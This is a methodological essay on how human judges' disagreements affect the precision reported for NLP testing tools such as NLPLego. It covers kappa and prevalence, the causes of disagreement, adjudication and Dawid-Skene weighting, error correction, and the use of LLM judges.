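Ji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.778 for question similarity, 0.711 for reading comprehension and 0.656 for sentiment analysis. They attribute the low sentiment figure to personal bias in how people label sentiment. The three kappas don't show that sentiment is harder to judge, because kappa also depends on the share of reports that are true, and that share, NLPLego's precision, varies between tasks. Sentiment may still be harder to judge, and other studies give some reason to think so.

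### How often did NLPLego's judges disagree?

If two judges each call the same share *p* of the reports true, rearranging the formula for kappa gives the share of reports they disagree about:

contested share = (1 − κ) × 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Ji and colleagues don't report the judges' raw agreement or label frequencies, so *p* is unknown. If *p* equaled the final precision, which is about 92.7% for question similarity, the judges would have disagreed on 0.222 × 2 × 0.927 × 0.073 = 3.0% of the reports for that task. The table gives the result for each task, calculated from the published kappas and precisions. The NLPLego paper doesn't report these shares.

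| Task | Kappa | Implied contested share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.711 | 1.5% |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.656 | 1.7% |
| Question similarity | 0.778 | 3.0% |

On this assumption, question similarity had both the highest kappa and the most disagreement. Sentiment had a lower kappa because more than 97% of its reports were true, which left little room for agreement beyond chance.

The same reversal occurs in *SEnti-Analyzer* (Herrmann, Obaidi and Klünder, 2022), which reports both statistics. The paper compares its sentiment tool's labels with labels that other researchers had given to two collections of programmers' messages. The labels matched for 79.8% of the messages from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and 72.0% of those from GitHub, a code-sharing site. But kappa was lower for Stack Overflow (0.225) than for GitHub (0.557), largely because 79% of the Stack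 Overflow messages were neutral.

The ranking of NLPLego's tasks could change if the sentiment kappa also covers reports from CheckList, the competing tool. CheckList's precision on sentiment was 66.5%. If each tool contributed the same number of reports, about 82% of all the reports would be true, and a kappa of 0.656 would mean that the judges disagreed on about 10% of all the reports. The disagreement rates for the other two tasks might also rise if they included CheckList's reports.

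The share of reports the judges disagreed on would be even higher if Ji and colleagues calculated kappa from the judges' answers about direction (should the new sentence be more positive or more negative?) instead of their true-or-false marks. If those answers were split evenly between positive and negative, a kappa of 0.656 would mean disagreement on 17% of reports. The published kappa could therefore reflect anything from almost no disagreement about sentiment to quite a lot.

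The differences between the kappas could also be due to chance. Suppose the judges read 800 of NLPLego's reports on sentiment and 800 on question similarity, 400 for each model. The implied shares would then give about 14 disputed reports for sentiment and 24 for question similarity. Five fewer disputed sentiment reports would have raised the kappa for sentiment to 0.778, the same as for question similarity. The observed difference of 0.12 between the two kappas is within the margin of about 0.2 given by the simple standard error formula for kappa. The counts of 14 and 24 are also too close to prove that question similarity was the more disputed task.

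### Fewer sentiment bugs in the journal version

The 2025 journal version of the NLPLego study reports 3,140 sentiment bugs instead of 5,301, and a mean precision of 93.1% instead of about 95.7%. Even if the judges changed their minds about sentiment, that can't explain most of the drop.

NLPLego originally filed 5,447 sentiment reports. If it had filed the same number again and only 3,140 were true, its precision on sentiment would have fallen to 58%. Its mean precision could not have exceeded 86%, even with perfect precision on the other two tasks, assuming the mean still weights the three tasks equally. NLPLego must therefore have filed far fewer sentiment reports the second time.

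The journal version also tests different systems, which could account for both changes. A model that makes fewer mistakes breaks the metamorphic relation less often, so the tool files fewer reports. The tool's own faults don't fall as much, so false alarms can make up a larger share of the remaining reports. The judges may also have been stricter, but we can't tell from the totals.

### Do people disagree about sentiment?

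Studies in which people labelled sentiment directly provide better evidence. Herrmann, Obaidi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Subjectivity of Emotions in Software Projects*, asked computer scientists, most of them students, to label 96 short messages as positive, neutral or negative. The messages came from the same two collections, and the participants got no guidelines. On average, a participant chose the preset label for 49% of the messages, and the mean kappa was 0.235. Individual kappas ranged from −0.253 to 0.627.

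Prevalence doesn't explain this low kappa. Herrmann and colleagues picked 32 messages with each of the three preset labels, so someone who labelled all 96 at random would match the preset label on a third of them on average, however often they used each label. The 49% match is not much better than that.

Combining the participants' answers reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. For each message, the researchers took the median answer, ranking neutral between negative and positive. This median matched the preset label for 60 of the 96 messages, with a kappa of 0.438. In 29 of the 36 mismatches, either the median or the preset label was neutral. The median was positive for only 13 messages, although 32 had a positive preset label.

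In the other seven mismatches, one label was positive and the other negative. The message "oh nice find, that's been bugging the crap out of me" had a negative preset label, but the participants' median was positive. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the original labellers reacted to words such as "bugging" and "crap", while the participants thought about what the whole message meant.

This survey compares people's labels with preset labels, not with each other's. If everyone had used the same strict definition of "positive", they would all have disagreed with the preset labels while agreeing perfectly with each other. But Herrmann and colleagues also cite an earlier study, by Imtiaz and others, that compared people directly. Three coders labelled the sentiment of GitHub comments using a written guide, and their kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.38.

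### Film reviews

Programmers' messages are quite different from NLPLego's test sentences, which it built from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews. Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, also used this collection. Usually three people rated each text on a scale from very negative to very positive, and the collection gives their average rating as a score from 0 to 1. Messerschmidt and colleagues counted scores up to 0.4 as negative and scores above 0.6 as positive. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label about 150,000 of the texts.

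GPT-4o's label matched the human label for 71% of the texts. One label was positive and the other negative for fewer than 2% of the texts, so most of the disagreement was again about what counts as neutral.

The researchers studied 457 of the texts with opposite labels to find out why they differed. They attributed 175 to context, meaning that the judgment depends on something outside the text, such as who is watching. For example, one reviewer wrote that a young audience would probably be happy with a film's "sloppy slapstick comedy". The human score was 0.37, which is negative, while GPT-4o labelled the text positive. An adult and a ten-year-old could each have good reason for their answer. The other 282 cases involved difficult wording, such as sarcasm, or phrases too short to interpret with confidence.

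Some of the short phrases are hard to judge because part of the original sentence is missing. "Going to win any academy awards" got a human score of 0.81, but GPT-4o labelled it negative. The word "any" suggests that the full sentence said the film was not going to win. The people seem to have rated the phrase as written, while GPT-4o may have filled in the missing negation. NLPLego also shortens sentences and has fragments judged on their own, so its judges may have faced similar cases.

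Two of the researchers discussed each of the 457 texts until they agreed on which label they preferred. They sided with the human label in 55.6% of cases and with GPT-4o in the rest. When people had said negative and GPT-4o positive, the researchers sided with GPT-4o 71% of the time. When the labels were the other way round, they sided with GPT-4o only 18% of the time. Overall, they preferred the positive label in about 76% of cases, whoever had chosen it, so the 55.6% figure may not show that people are slightly better at the task.

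The selection of texts probably explains part of this. Messerschmidt and colleagues kept positive human labels only if the score was at least 0.8, but they kept negative ones up to the cut-off of 0.4. Many of the "negative" texts were therefore close to neutral. A score of 0.39 could mean that three people all found a phrase slightly negative, or that two disliked it and one thought it was praise. Only the second case is a real disagreement, but the average doesn't distinguish between them.

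These studies make it plausible that sentiment caused disagreements among NLPLego's judges. They can't be used to estimate how many, because NLPLego's judges only compared two versions of a sentence and didn't have to separate neutral sentences from positive or negative ones.

### Is sentiment worse than the other tasks?

Ji and colleagues compare sentiment with two other tasks, and people also disagree about at least one of those. The seed questions for question similarity came from Quora Question Pairs, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, labeled for whether the two questions mean the same thing. In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), five crowdworkers labeled each pair, and their majority answer matched the official labels less often than two language models did, one of them Google's BERT. The paper attributes this to the guidelines, because it was hard to write short instructions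 that captured what counts as the same question.

The models had an advantage because they had learned from many thousands of labelled pairs and could pick up unwritten conventions. A judge could reasonably say that "How do I learn to cook?" and "What is the best way to learn cooking?" mean the same thing or that they don't, depending on how much weight they give to "best". Two people with different views would disagree about many such pairs without either being emotional or biased.

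Natural language inference, which NLPLego didn't test, has the same problem. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people still disagreed about what follows from a sentence after seeing more context.

To find out whether sentiment is harder than the other tasks, a researcher would need the same judges to label all three, with a similar mix of true and false reports in each. None of the studies above did this, so sentiment could be the hardest of NLPLego's tasks, question similarity could be, or the tasks could be about equally hard.

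### Four reasons why judges disagree

"Personal bias" is also only one of several possible causes of disagreement, and a low kappa doesn't show which one is responsible. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that agreement statistics measure overall reliability but don't show whether people made mistakes, held different opinions or had incomplete guidelines.

Researchers have proposed several lists of causes of disagreement between judges. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) pairs each cause with a remedy, such as retraining people who didn't follow the instructions or rewriting instructions that leave the answer open. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier list that separates sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. The table shows the four causes that matter most when judging bug reports. Its examples are invented, except for the phrase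 about awards.

| Cause | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | "Going to win any academy awards" may have lost a "not" | Many judges split, and some of them can see both readings |
| Differing standards | One judge takes "terrifying" as praise for a horror film and another never does | Each judge gives the same answer again weeks later |
| Vague instructions | Nobody has told the judges whether a slight change in a question's meaning counts | New judges with clearer instructions disagree less |
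| Carelessness | A judge overlooks "hardly" | The judge changes the answer on a second look, and most other judges disagree with the first one |

These causes need different responses. More training helps with carelessness, but even a well-trained judge can't know whether a missing word was "not". Clearer instructions can settle a difference in standards, but only if the researchers have a reason to prefer one standard.

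Many researchers now use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that isn't simply error. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Plank with showing that such variation is widespread in language tasks and questioning whether models should be scored against a single correct label.

This idea applies only partly to bug reports. If readers are evenly split on whether a phrase is positive, neither answer from a model is wrong, but a report can still be true if the model's answers contradict each other.

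Texts that people disagree about may also be more common in a tool's reports than in ordinary data. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* describes ChaosNLI, a 2020 collection in which 100 people labeled each inference example. Models were almost perfect on examples where people agreed, but did no better than chance where people disagreed. If today's models give inconsistent answers on such texts, a tool that looks for inconsistent answers will find many of them. Judges could then disagree about reports more often than about randomly chosen sentences.

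### Asking more judges

With only two judges per report, carelessness and ambiguity can produce the same rate of disagreement. If each judge independently makes a careless mistake on 5% of reports, they will disagree on 9.5% of reports. They will also disagree on 9.5% if they never make careless mistakes but 19% of the reports are so ambiguous that each judge is equally likely to call them true or false.

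Having ten judges rate each report would distinguish these two cases. If the only problem is carelessness, at least eight of the ten will agree on about 99% of the reports. If the problem is ambiguity, at least eight will agree on only about 83%, and the judges will split fairly evenly on most of the rest.

Hiring ten judges is expensive, but they don't have to read every report. In the calculation for NLPLego, about 14 of 800 sentiment reports were contested, so sending only those to ten new judges would take about 140 verdicts. The tester should mix in some reports on which the first two judges agreed. Otherwise the new judges may realise that every case is difficult.

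Asking each judge whether a text has more than one reasonable reading may take even less work. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual crowdworkers can recognise ambiguity in inference examples, and that this ambiguity explains much of the variation in their labels. However, people don't fully agree about ambiguity either. Four validators labelled the same 50 examples from the study, and their kappas ranged from 0.44 for "neutral" to 0.65 for "entailment". Asking about ambiguity can identify likely problem texts, but a judge who sees only one reading may have missed another.

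A split among ten judges doesn't prove that the text is ambiguous, because it could also come from two groups with different standards. For instance, horror fans might consistently disagree with everyone else about whether "terrifying" is praise.

### Asking the same judge twice

To tell a stable standard from a passing mistake, a tester can give judges some of the same reports again after they have had time to forget them. A judge who has a consistent but unusual standard should repeat the earlier answers, while one who was careless or torn between two readings will often change them.

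*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes a statistical model that separates these effects. It has one term for how hard or ambiguous an item is for everyone, another for a person's stable tendencies, such as strictness, and a third for moment-to-moment noise within a person. It also allows for people interpreting an item differently without any of them being wrong. Estimating the noise within a person separately requires repeated labels from that person, which a study doesn't provide if each judge reads each report only once.

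*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) applied the test to ambiguous images of events, which people rated numerically and then rated again five months later. The correlation between a person's own two sets of ratings was 0.788, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 between different people. People were more consistent with themselves than with others, so stable differences between people explain some of the disagreement. But much of it would have occurred even if every rating had come from the same person.

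Ji and colleagues could have tested their explanation, personal bias, by having NLPLego's judges relabel some of the sentiment reports. Personal bias should make each judge agree with their own earlier labels much more than with the other judges' labels. If both kinds of agreement were equally low, ambiguity or carelessness would be the more likely cause.

### Changing the instructions

The survey of programmers' messages gives some evidence that guidelines help. The researchers who labelled the GitHub messages followed written rules based on a theory of emotions, while those who labelled the Stack Overflow messages apparently didn't use any. Participants agreed more with the GitHub labels, a statistically significant difference (mean kappa of 0.275 compared with 0.208).

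But the two collections also contain different kinds of messages, so the guidelines may not be the cause. The participants' median was the opposite of the preset label in seven cases, all from the GitHub collection. One was "I have no idea either, I just trust the spray guys", which was labelled positive. The theory lists trust as a form of love, and Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the labellers applied this rule to the word "trust". If so, the guidelines made the labellers more consistent but led them to a label that most readers would reject.

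A fairer test would give the same reports to two comparable groups of new judges, one with the old instructions and one with the revised ones. If judges in the second group disagree with each other less, the old instructions were probably too vague. The tester should also read the reports on which agreement improved, because a rule to treat a particular word as positive wherever it appears may only have hidden an ambiguity.

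### Watching for a change over time

Carelessness can also show up as a change in the pattern of disagreement during a project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled in batches by people. Disagreements between "negative" and "neutral" were the most common in every batch, with 1,448 cases overall. The paper attributes them to how indirectly Setswana speakers express political criticism.

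In batches 5 to 7, kappa fell because people confused all the pairs of labels more often. Harder texts might also have lowered kappa, but they would probably have mainly increased confusion between negative and neutral. The paper attributes the drop instead to "autopilot labelling", in which people stop reading closely, and to scheduling that had people label the same texts at different times.

A tester can look for the same pattern by recording when each judge labels each bug report. If most disputes throughout a long session are about negation, the texts or the instructions probably need attention. If the judges start to disagree about every kind of report near the end, they probably need a break.

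## How does a disagreement become one verdict, and how far can it move precision?

Researchers need a verdict on each contested report before they can count it towards precision. In the kappa example, two judges agreed that 150 of the 200 reports were true and 20 were false, but disagreed on the other 30. Counting all 30 as false gives a precision of 150/200, or 75%, while counting them all as true gives 180/200, or 90%. The published figure can fall anywhere in that range, depending on how the researchers settle those 30 reports.

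Many papers don't report how they resolved disagreements between annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of human labelling from papers at the main language technology conferences. Of about 1,900 labelling tasks from 2022 to 2025, 75.6% had no reported method of resolving disagreements, though some of these needed none because only one person labelled each item. The papers reported a majority vote for 12.0% of tasks, discussion for 5.5%, an expert's decision for 2.2% and a third annotator for 1.4%.

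### Talking it through

NLPLego's eight judges discussed every contested report together. Besides correcting slips, a discussion can reveal that the judges were using different definitions.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much discussion can change a verdict. Three retina specialists separately graded nearly 2,000 photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed the photographs on which they differed until they agreed. Each specialist alone had found 74% to 82% of the cases graded at least moderate in the final consensus. A majority vote of their first grades would have found 88%, and discussion added the other 12%. The specialists also discovered that some of them had been looking for one kind of deposit in a wider area than the protocol specified.

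This comparison treats the consensus as the correct answer, so the study can't prove that the extra cases were real. Three specialists who had persuaded each other to define the disease too broadly would have produced similar figures.

A group may also follow its most senior or most confident member. In *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers*, a team rated the quality of published research reviews and settled disagreements by consensus. The other members overruled the senior author less often than they overruled each other. The team acknowledges that this might reflect greater expertise.

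Confidence is useful in a discussion if confident people are more often right. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites an experiment in which working together increased errors more for overconfident pairs than for other pairs. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, people should defer to confidence most when arguments are hard to put into words. A judge in a reading comprehension task can point to the answer in the passage, but it is harder to prove that "quiet" is praise, so deference is a bigger risk in sentiment tasks.

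*Ten practices for successful study coding in research syntheses* recommends giving people a list of their disagreements before they meet, so that they can find their own mistakes. A third team member then joins them to discuss any disagreements that remain. With eight judges, it would also help if the six who hadn't labelled a contested report wrote down their verdicts before anyone spoke, so that the researchers had eight independent opinions.

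### A third judge or a majority vote

Researchers can ask a third judge to decide instead of holding a discussion. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists graded eye photographs without seeing each other's grades, and a senior retina specialist decided the cases on which they differed. In the example with 200 reports, this would take only 30 extra readings, but the result would depend on how strict one person is. Precision would be 87% if the third judge accepted 24 of the 30 reports, and 80% if the judge accepted 10.

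With only two possible labels, a majority vote among three judges produces the same verdicts as having a third judge settle disagreements between the first two. The third judge's label decides the outcome only when the first two disagree, so a majority vote depends just as much on one person. Having the third judge read all 200 reports is still useful because the judge doesn't know which ones are contested, and the extra labels help show how reliable each judge is.

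Majority votes are also less trustworthy on contested reports than overall. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority is right on 97.2% of all reports, but on only 90% of those where they split two to one, the same as a single judge. If the judges find those reports unusually hard, the majority will do worse. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists split two to one on whether 26 patients needed a referral. An automated grading device's results matched the majority's decision for 12 patients and the minority's for 14. The sample is small and the device can also be wrong, but this result does not strongly support the majority.

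### Weighting judges by their reliability

A vote gives a careless judge as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. The paper's example was patient records, but the method also works for bug reports.

Each judge has two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real bugs that the judge calls true, and specificity is the share of false alarms that the judge calls false. The method estimates these rates as follows:

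1. Give each report a starting probability of being real, such as the share of judges who called it true.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the tool's precision and each judge's two rates. Precision is the average probability. To get a judge's sensitivity, add up the probabilities of the reports that the judge called true and divide by the sum for all reports. For specificity, do the same with the probabilities of being false and the reports that the judge called false.
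3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability that each report is real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the estimated precision. Let *L*₁ be the probability of the judges' labels if the report is real, found by multiplying together the probability of each judge's label. Let *L*₀ be the same product if the report is a false alarm. Then:

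P(real) = *p* × *L*₁ / (*p* × *L*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *L*₀)

Here is one round for three judges and four reports.

| Report | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Starting probability | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | True | True | False | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | False | False | True | 33% | 7% |
| 4 | False | False | False | 0% | 2% |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so the estimated precision is 2/4, or 50%. Judge A called reports 1 and 2 true, which gives a sensitivity of (1 + 0.67)/2, or 83%. Judge B has the same sensitivity, and judge C's is (1 + 0.33)/2, or 67%. In this example, each judge's specificity equals their sensitivity. For report 2, *L*₁ is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 and *L*₀ is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, so the probability that the report is real rises to 93%.

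In the next round, judge C's rates fall to 53%, barely better than guessing. This is the right result if C is careless. But if A and B made the same mistake on reports 2 and 3 and only C judged them correctly, the method assigns increasing probability to the wrong answers.

The method's verdict can also differ from the majority's. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example that applies easily to bug reports. Suppose 80% of reports are real. Two judges, who reject 40% and 30% of real bugs, call a report false. A third judge, who accepts only 10% of false alarms, calls it real. The report has an 89% chance of being real. This is partly because the tool's precision is high. If only half of all reports were real, the chance would be 66%.

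*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods on simulated data with three labels per item. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the correct labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. When the simulated annotators' errors depended on the true class, as with a judge who is lenient about false alarms, majority vote recovered 79.4% and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%. Giving each annotator a single weight did no better than majority vote in either case, so the benefit came from estimating separate error rates for the two classes.

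### Dropping the contested reports

Researchers can also discard the contested reports, as Riccio and Tonella did with their images. In the example, 150 of the remaining 170 reports are true, so precision is 88%. That is close to the top of the possible range, even though none of the contested reports has been shown to be true.

Dropping the contested reports gives the right precision only if they include the same share of real bugs as the others, which would be about 26 of the 30. This seems unlikely, since two trained judges disagreed about every one of them. Discarding doubtful cases makes sense when building a clean set of examples, but a developer who uses the tool will have to deal with the doubtful reports too.

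### Publishing the range

However researchers settle disagreements, they should publish the range of possible precision as well as the final figure, for example "84% after discussion, and between 75% and 90% depending on how contested reports are settled". Calculating the range requires no extra labelling and no assumptions about the contested reports. Its width equals the share of reports that are contested, so readers can see how much the method of settling disagreements could change the figure.

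The ends of the range are too extreme to be likely, since nobody believes that all 30 contested reports are false, but readers still have the final figure as the best estimate. A precise tool with clear reports will have a narrow range anyway. If NLPLego's judges disagreed on only 3.0% of question similarity reports, as their kappa may imply, their discussions could have moved precision by at most 3 points.

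The range doesn't include sampling error. If the 200 reports are a random sample from a longer list, the lower limit of the Wilson interval for 150 true reports is 69%, and the upper limit for 180 is 93%. Researchers could publish 69% to 93% to cover both judge disagreement and sampling error.

### When one person decides a third of the labels

How contested reports are settled matters much more when human judges often disagree. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges to find design issues in class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system and how they are related. The LLM judges compared each diagram with a written description of the system. Three models, each with two prompts, reported 428 issues in ten diagrams, and people had to check these suspected bugs.

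Four people with expertise in software modelling checked the issues. Two of them independently labelled each issue valid, invalid or uncertain, and they gave the same label to 65% of the issues (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.32). An additional annotator then settled every disagreement and uncertain case. The table shows the resulting precision.

| Model | Precision |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 63.7% |
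| gpt-5-mini | 35.5% |
| gemma4:e4b | 31.6% |

The prompt also made a large difference. Precision was 48.6% with the more detailed prompt and 26.9% with the shorter one.

The additional annotator decided about 150 of the 428 labels, plus any issues that both of the first two had marked uncertain. Depending on those decisions, precision across all the issues could therefore vary by at least 35 points. The paper doesn't break the contested issues down by model, so readers can't calculate a range for each model. The 63.7% is best understood as the share of gpt-5.3-codex's issues that were confirmed under this procedure. A stricter additional annotator could have produced a much lower figure from the same initial labels.

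The models' ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. A lenient adjudicator would probably raise the precision of all three models, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain gpt-5.3-codex's 28-point lead. The 3.9-point gap between the other two models is much less certain. If each model reported about a third of the issues, changing about six verdicts would close it.

Delcourt and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication "does not eliminate the underlying ambiguity of the task". They could find out how much the results depend on the adjudicator by having a second person decide the same contested issues without seeing the first person's decisions.

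### Correcting for judges' mistakes

So far, the range has assumed that the judges are right whenever they agree. A more realistic approach is to treat a judge like a medical test that sometimes gives the wrong result. Let *p* be the tool's true precision, *Se* the judge's sensitivity and *Sp* the judge's specificity. The share of reports that the judge calls true, *o*, is on average:

*o* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

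If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and true precision is 90%, the observed precision is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 87.5%. The first term is the real bugs that the judge accepts, and the second is the false alarms that the judge wrongly accepts. The observed precision is too low even though the judge is worse at recognising false alarms than real bugs, because there are nine times as many real bugs. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel when true precision is 80%, and below that the observed precision is too high.

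Differences between tools also shrink. Two tools with true precisions of 90% and 70% would appear to have 87.5% and 72.5%, so a 20-point gap would look like a 15-point gap.

If the two rates are known, we can solve the equation for *p*:

*p̂* = (*o* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In the example, (0.875 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) recovers the true 90%.

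The formula can produce impossible answers if the rates are wrong. With the same judge, it corrects an observed precision of 97% to 103%. It fails completely when *Se* + *Sp* is 1, because the judge is then equally likely to accept a real bug and a false alarm.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the tester estimates sensitivity from *m* known real bugs and specificity from *r* known false alarms. For *n* reports, the standard error that Edwards and colleagues give is:

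SE = √(*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p̂*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m* + (1 − *p̂*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*r*) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With 200 reports and an observed precision of 87.5%, the margin of error is 4.6 points before correcting for the judge's errors. Correction raises it to 6.1 points if the judge's error rates are known exactly, and to 8.1 points if they are estimated from 100 real bugs and 50 false alarms. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, correcting the results of rapid HIV tests lowered the estimated infection rate from 5.3% to 2.4% but raised the standard error from 1.5 to 3.7 points, mostly because the data on the test's accuracy included only 32 uninfected people.

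The known cases must also resemble the reports. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) stresses that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested. A judge who rejects every obviously garbled sentence may still accept many subtle changes of meaning. If the known false alarms are mostly garbled sentences, the tester will overestimate the judge's specificity.

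We can use the same equations to compare the ways of handling contested reports. Suppose true precision is 90% and two judges with the rates above make independent errors.

| How the verdicts are reached | Expected precision |
|---|---|
| One judge labels everything | 87.5% |
| Two judges, contested reports dropped | 92.5% |
| Two judges, an equally accurate third decides | 90.4% |
| Two judges, an infallible third decides | 90.2% |

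Dropping the reports that the first two judges disagree on overestimates the tool's precision, because about 27% of those reports are false alarms, compared with 10% of all reports. Letting a third judge decide them gives an estimate very close to the true precision, even if that judge is no more accurate than the first two. This is partly luck, because the remaining errors in each direction nearly cancel.

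### What two judges can't reveal

Two judges' disagreements are not enough to estimate their rates without known cases. There are five unknowns (the tool's precision and two rates for each judge), but only three of the four counts in the two-by-two table are independent, because the four must add up to the total.

Very different explanations can therefore fit the same table. Each column below describes two equally accurate judges whose errors are independent.

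| | Strict judges | Lenient judges |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 90.8% | 69.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 57.1% |

The expected counts for both pairs of judges match the running example exactly, with 150 reports agreed true, 20 agreed false and 30 contested. With the lenient judges, true precision is below 75%, the bottom of the earlier range, because many of the reports they both call true are false alarms.

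A third judge can distinguish the two explanations. Of the 20 reports that the first two judges called false, the third should also reject about 19 if all three are strict, but only about 11 if all three are lenient. Three judges can produce eight patterns of labels, which give seven independent counts. There are seven unknowns, so Lewis and Torgerson explain that it is generally possible to estimate them all. This is why Dawid and Skene's method normally needs at least three judges. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two automatic labellers, but used 400 human labels to provide the missing information.

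Another solution is to have the same two judges label reports from two tools with different precisions. This gives six unknowns and six independent counts. The judges must be equally accurate on both tools' reports, which may not hold for NLPLego and CheckList, although their precisions on sentiment are far apart. Ji and colleagues found that 90% of CheckList's failed sentiment tests involved an inserted negation, and judges could easily be better or worse at those than at NLPLego's more varied sentences.

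All these calculations also require the judges' errors to be independent. Passonneau and Carpenter describe annotators who tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which made them agree more often than equally accurate annotators with independent errors would. Three judges who learned the same wrong rule will accept the same false alarms, and their labels will look just like those of three accurate judges examining a more precise tool.

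The effect can be large in medical testing. In a three-test example from Lewis and Torgerson, the estimated share of infected subjects was 18.3% when the tests' errors were assumed to be independent and 36.2% when two of the tests were allowed to share errors. They also cite a comparison with known answers, in which a model using three tests overestimated the tests' accuracy and estimated that 42% of subjects had a disease when the true figure was 54%.

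Modeling shared errors adds unknowns, and three judges provide no spare counts to estimate them. A fourth judge would help, but if all four had the same training, a mistake they all made would still be undetectable. A judge with different training, or answers from outside the group, would be more useful.

### When there is no single right verdict

All these methods assume that every report is either true or false. This is reasonable when the question is whether a passage contains an answer, but less so when readers persistently disagree about what counts as praise. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* points out that majority votes discard real ambiguity, and so does any other method that keeps only one label.

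The alternative is to publish the share of judges who call each report a bug. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers kept such label distributions for only 0.6% of tasks in 2022–2025. In the running example, the share is 100% for 150 reports, 50% for 30 and 0% for 20. The average share is 82.5%, which is also the average of the two judges' separate precisions.

The average alone doesn't show how much the judges disagreed, because it would also be 82.5% if they agreed on everything and called 165 reports true. Researchers should also publish the number of reports at each level of support. They need more than two judges for the contested reports, since a one-to-one split is weak evidence of how a larger group would divide.

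The shares depend on who the judges are. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that members of a demographic group are usually well placed to decide whether a statement harms that group. If a tool reports offensive chatbot replies, the small minority of judges who call a reply a bug could include every judge it insults. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found high disagreement between different groups of annotators rating arguments. Where such differences are likely, researchers should publish the shares for each group separately.

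The share of judges who call a report a bug is also different from the probability that Dawid and Skene's method produces. A 60% probability means the report has a right answer but the labels leave it in doubt, so more judges should reduce the doubt. If 60% of judges call a report a bug because they have a different standard from the rest, more judges will only make the estimate of the split more accurate.

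However, the judges should have a chance to correct simple mistakes before the researchers calculate the shares. If nine judges overlook "hardly" and one notices it, the report may be a real bug even though its share is 10%.

Developers can then choose a threshold to suit their purpose. Someone looking for replies that might offend customers could read every report that at least two in ten judges call a bug. Someone retraining a model on the reports should use only those that nearly all judges call bugs, because false alarms do more harm there.

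## Can a language model take the place of the human judges?

An LLM judge can label every report a tool files, which is rarely practical for people. But people still have to label a random sample of the reports to find out how often the LLM judge is wrong. A tester can use that sample to correct the LLM judge's estimate of the tool's precision, and the corrected estimate often has a smaller margin of error than one based on the human labels alone.

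Language models are appealing as judges mainly because they can label far more responses than people can. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) looked for failures that appear only when a model gets the same request many times. They tested two small models on 5,694 requests from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, sending each request 150 times to each model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled all 1.7 million or so responses. A person reading one response a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly ten years to get through them.

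An LLM judge may make the same mistakes as the model or tool it is checking. For example, if the model under test misses the sarcasm in a film review, a similar model acting as judge may miss it too and reject a real bug.

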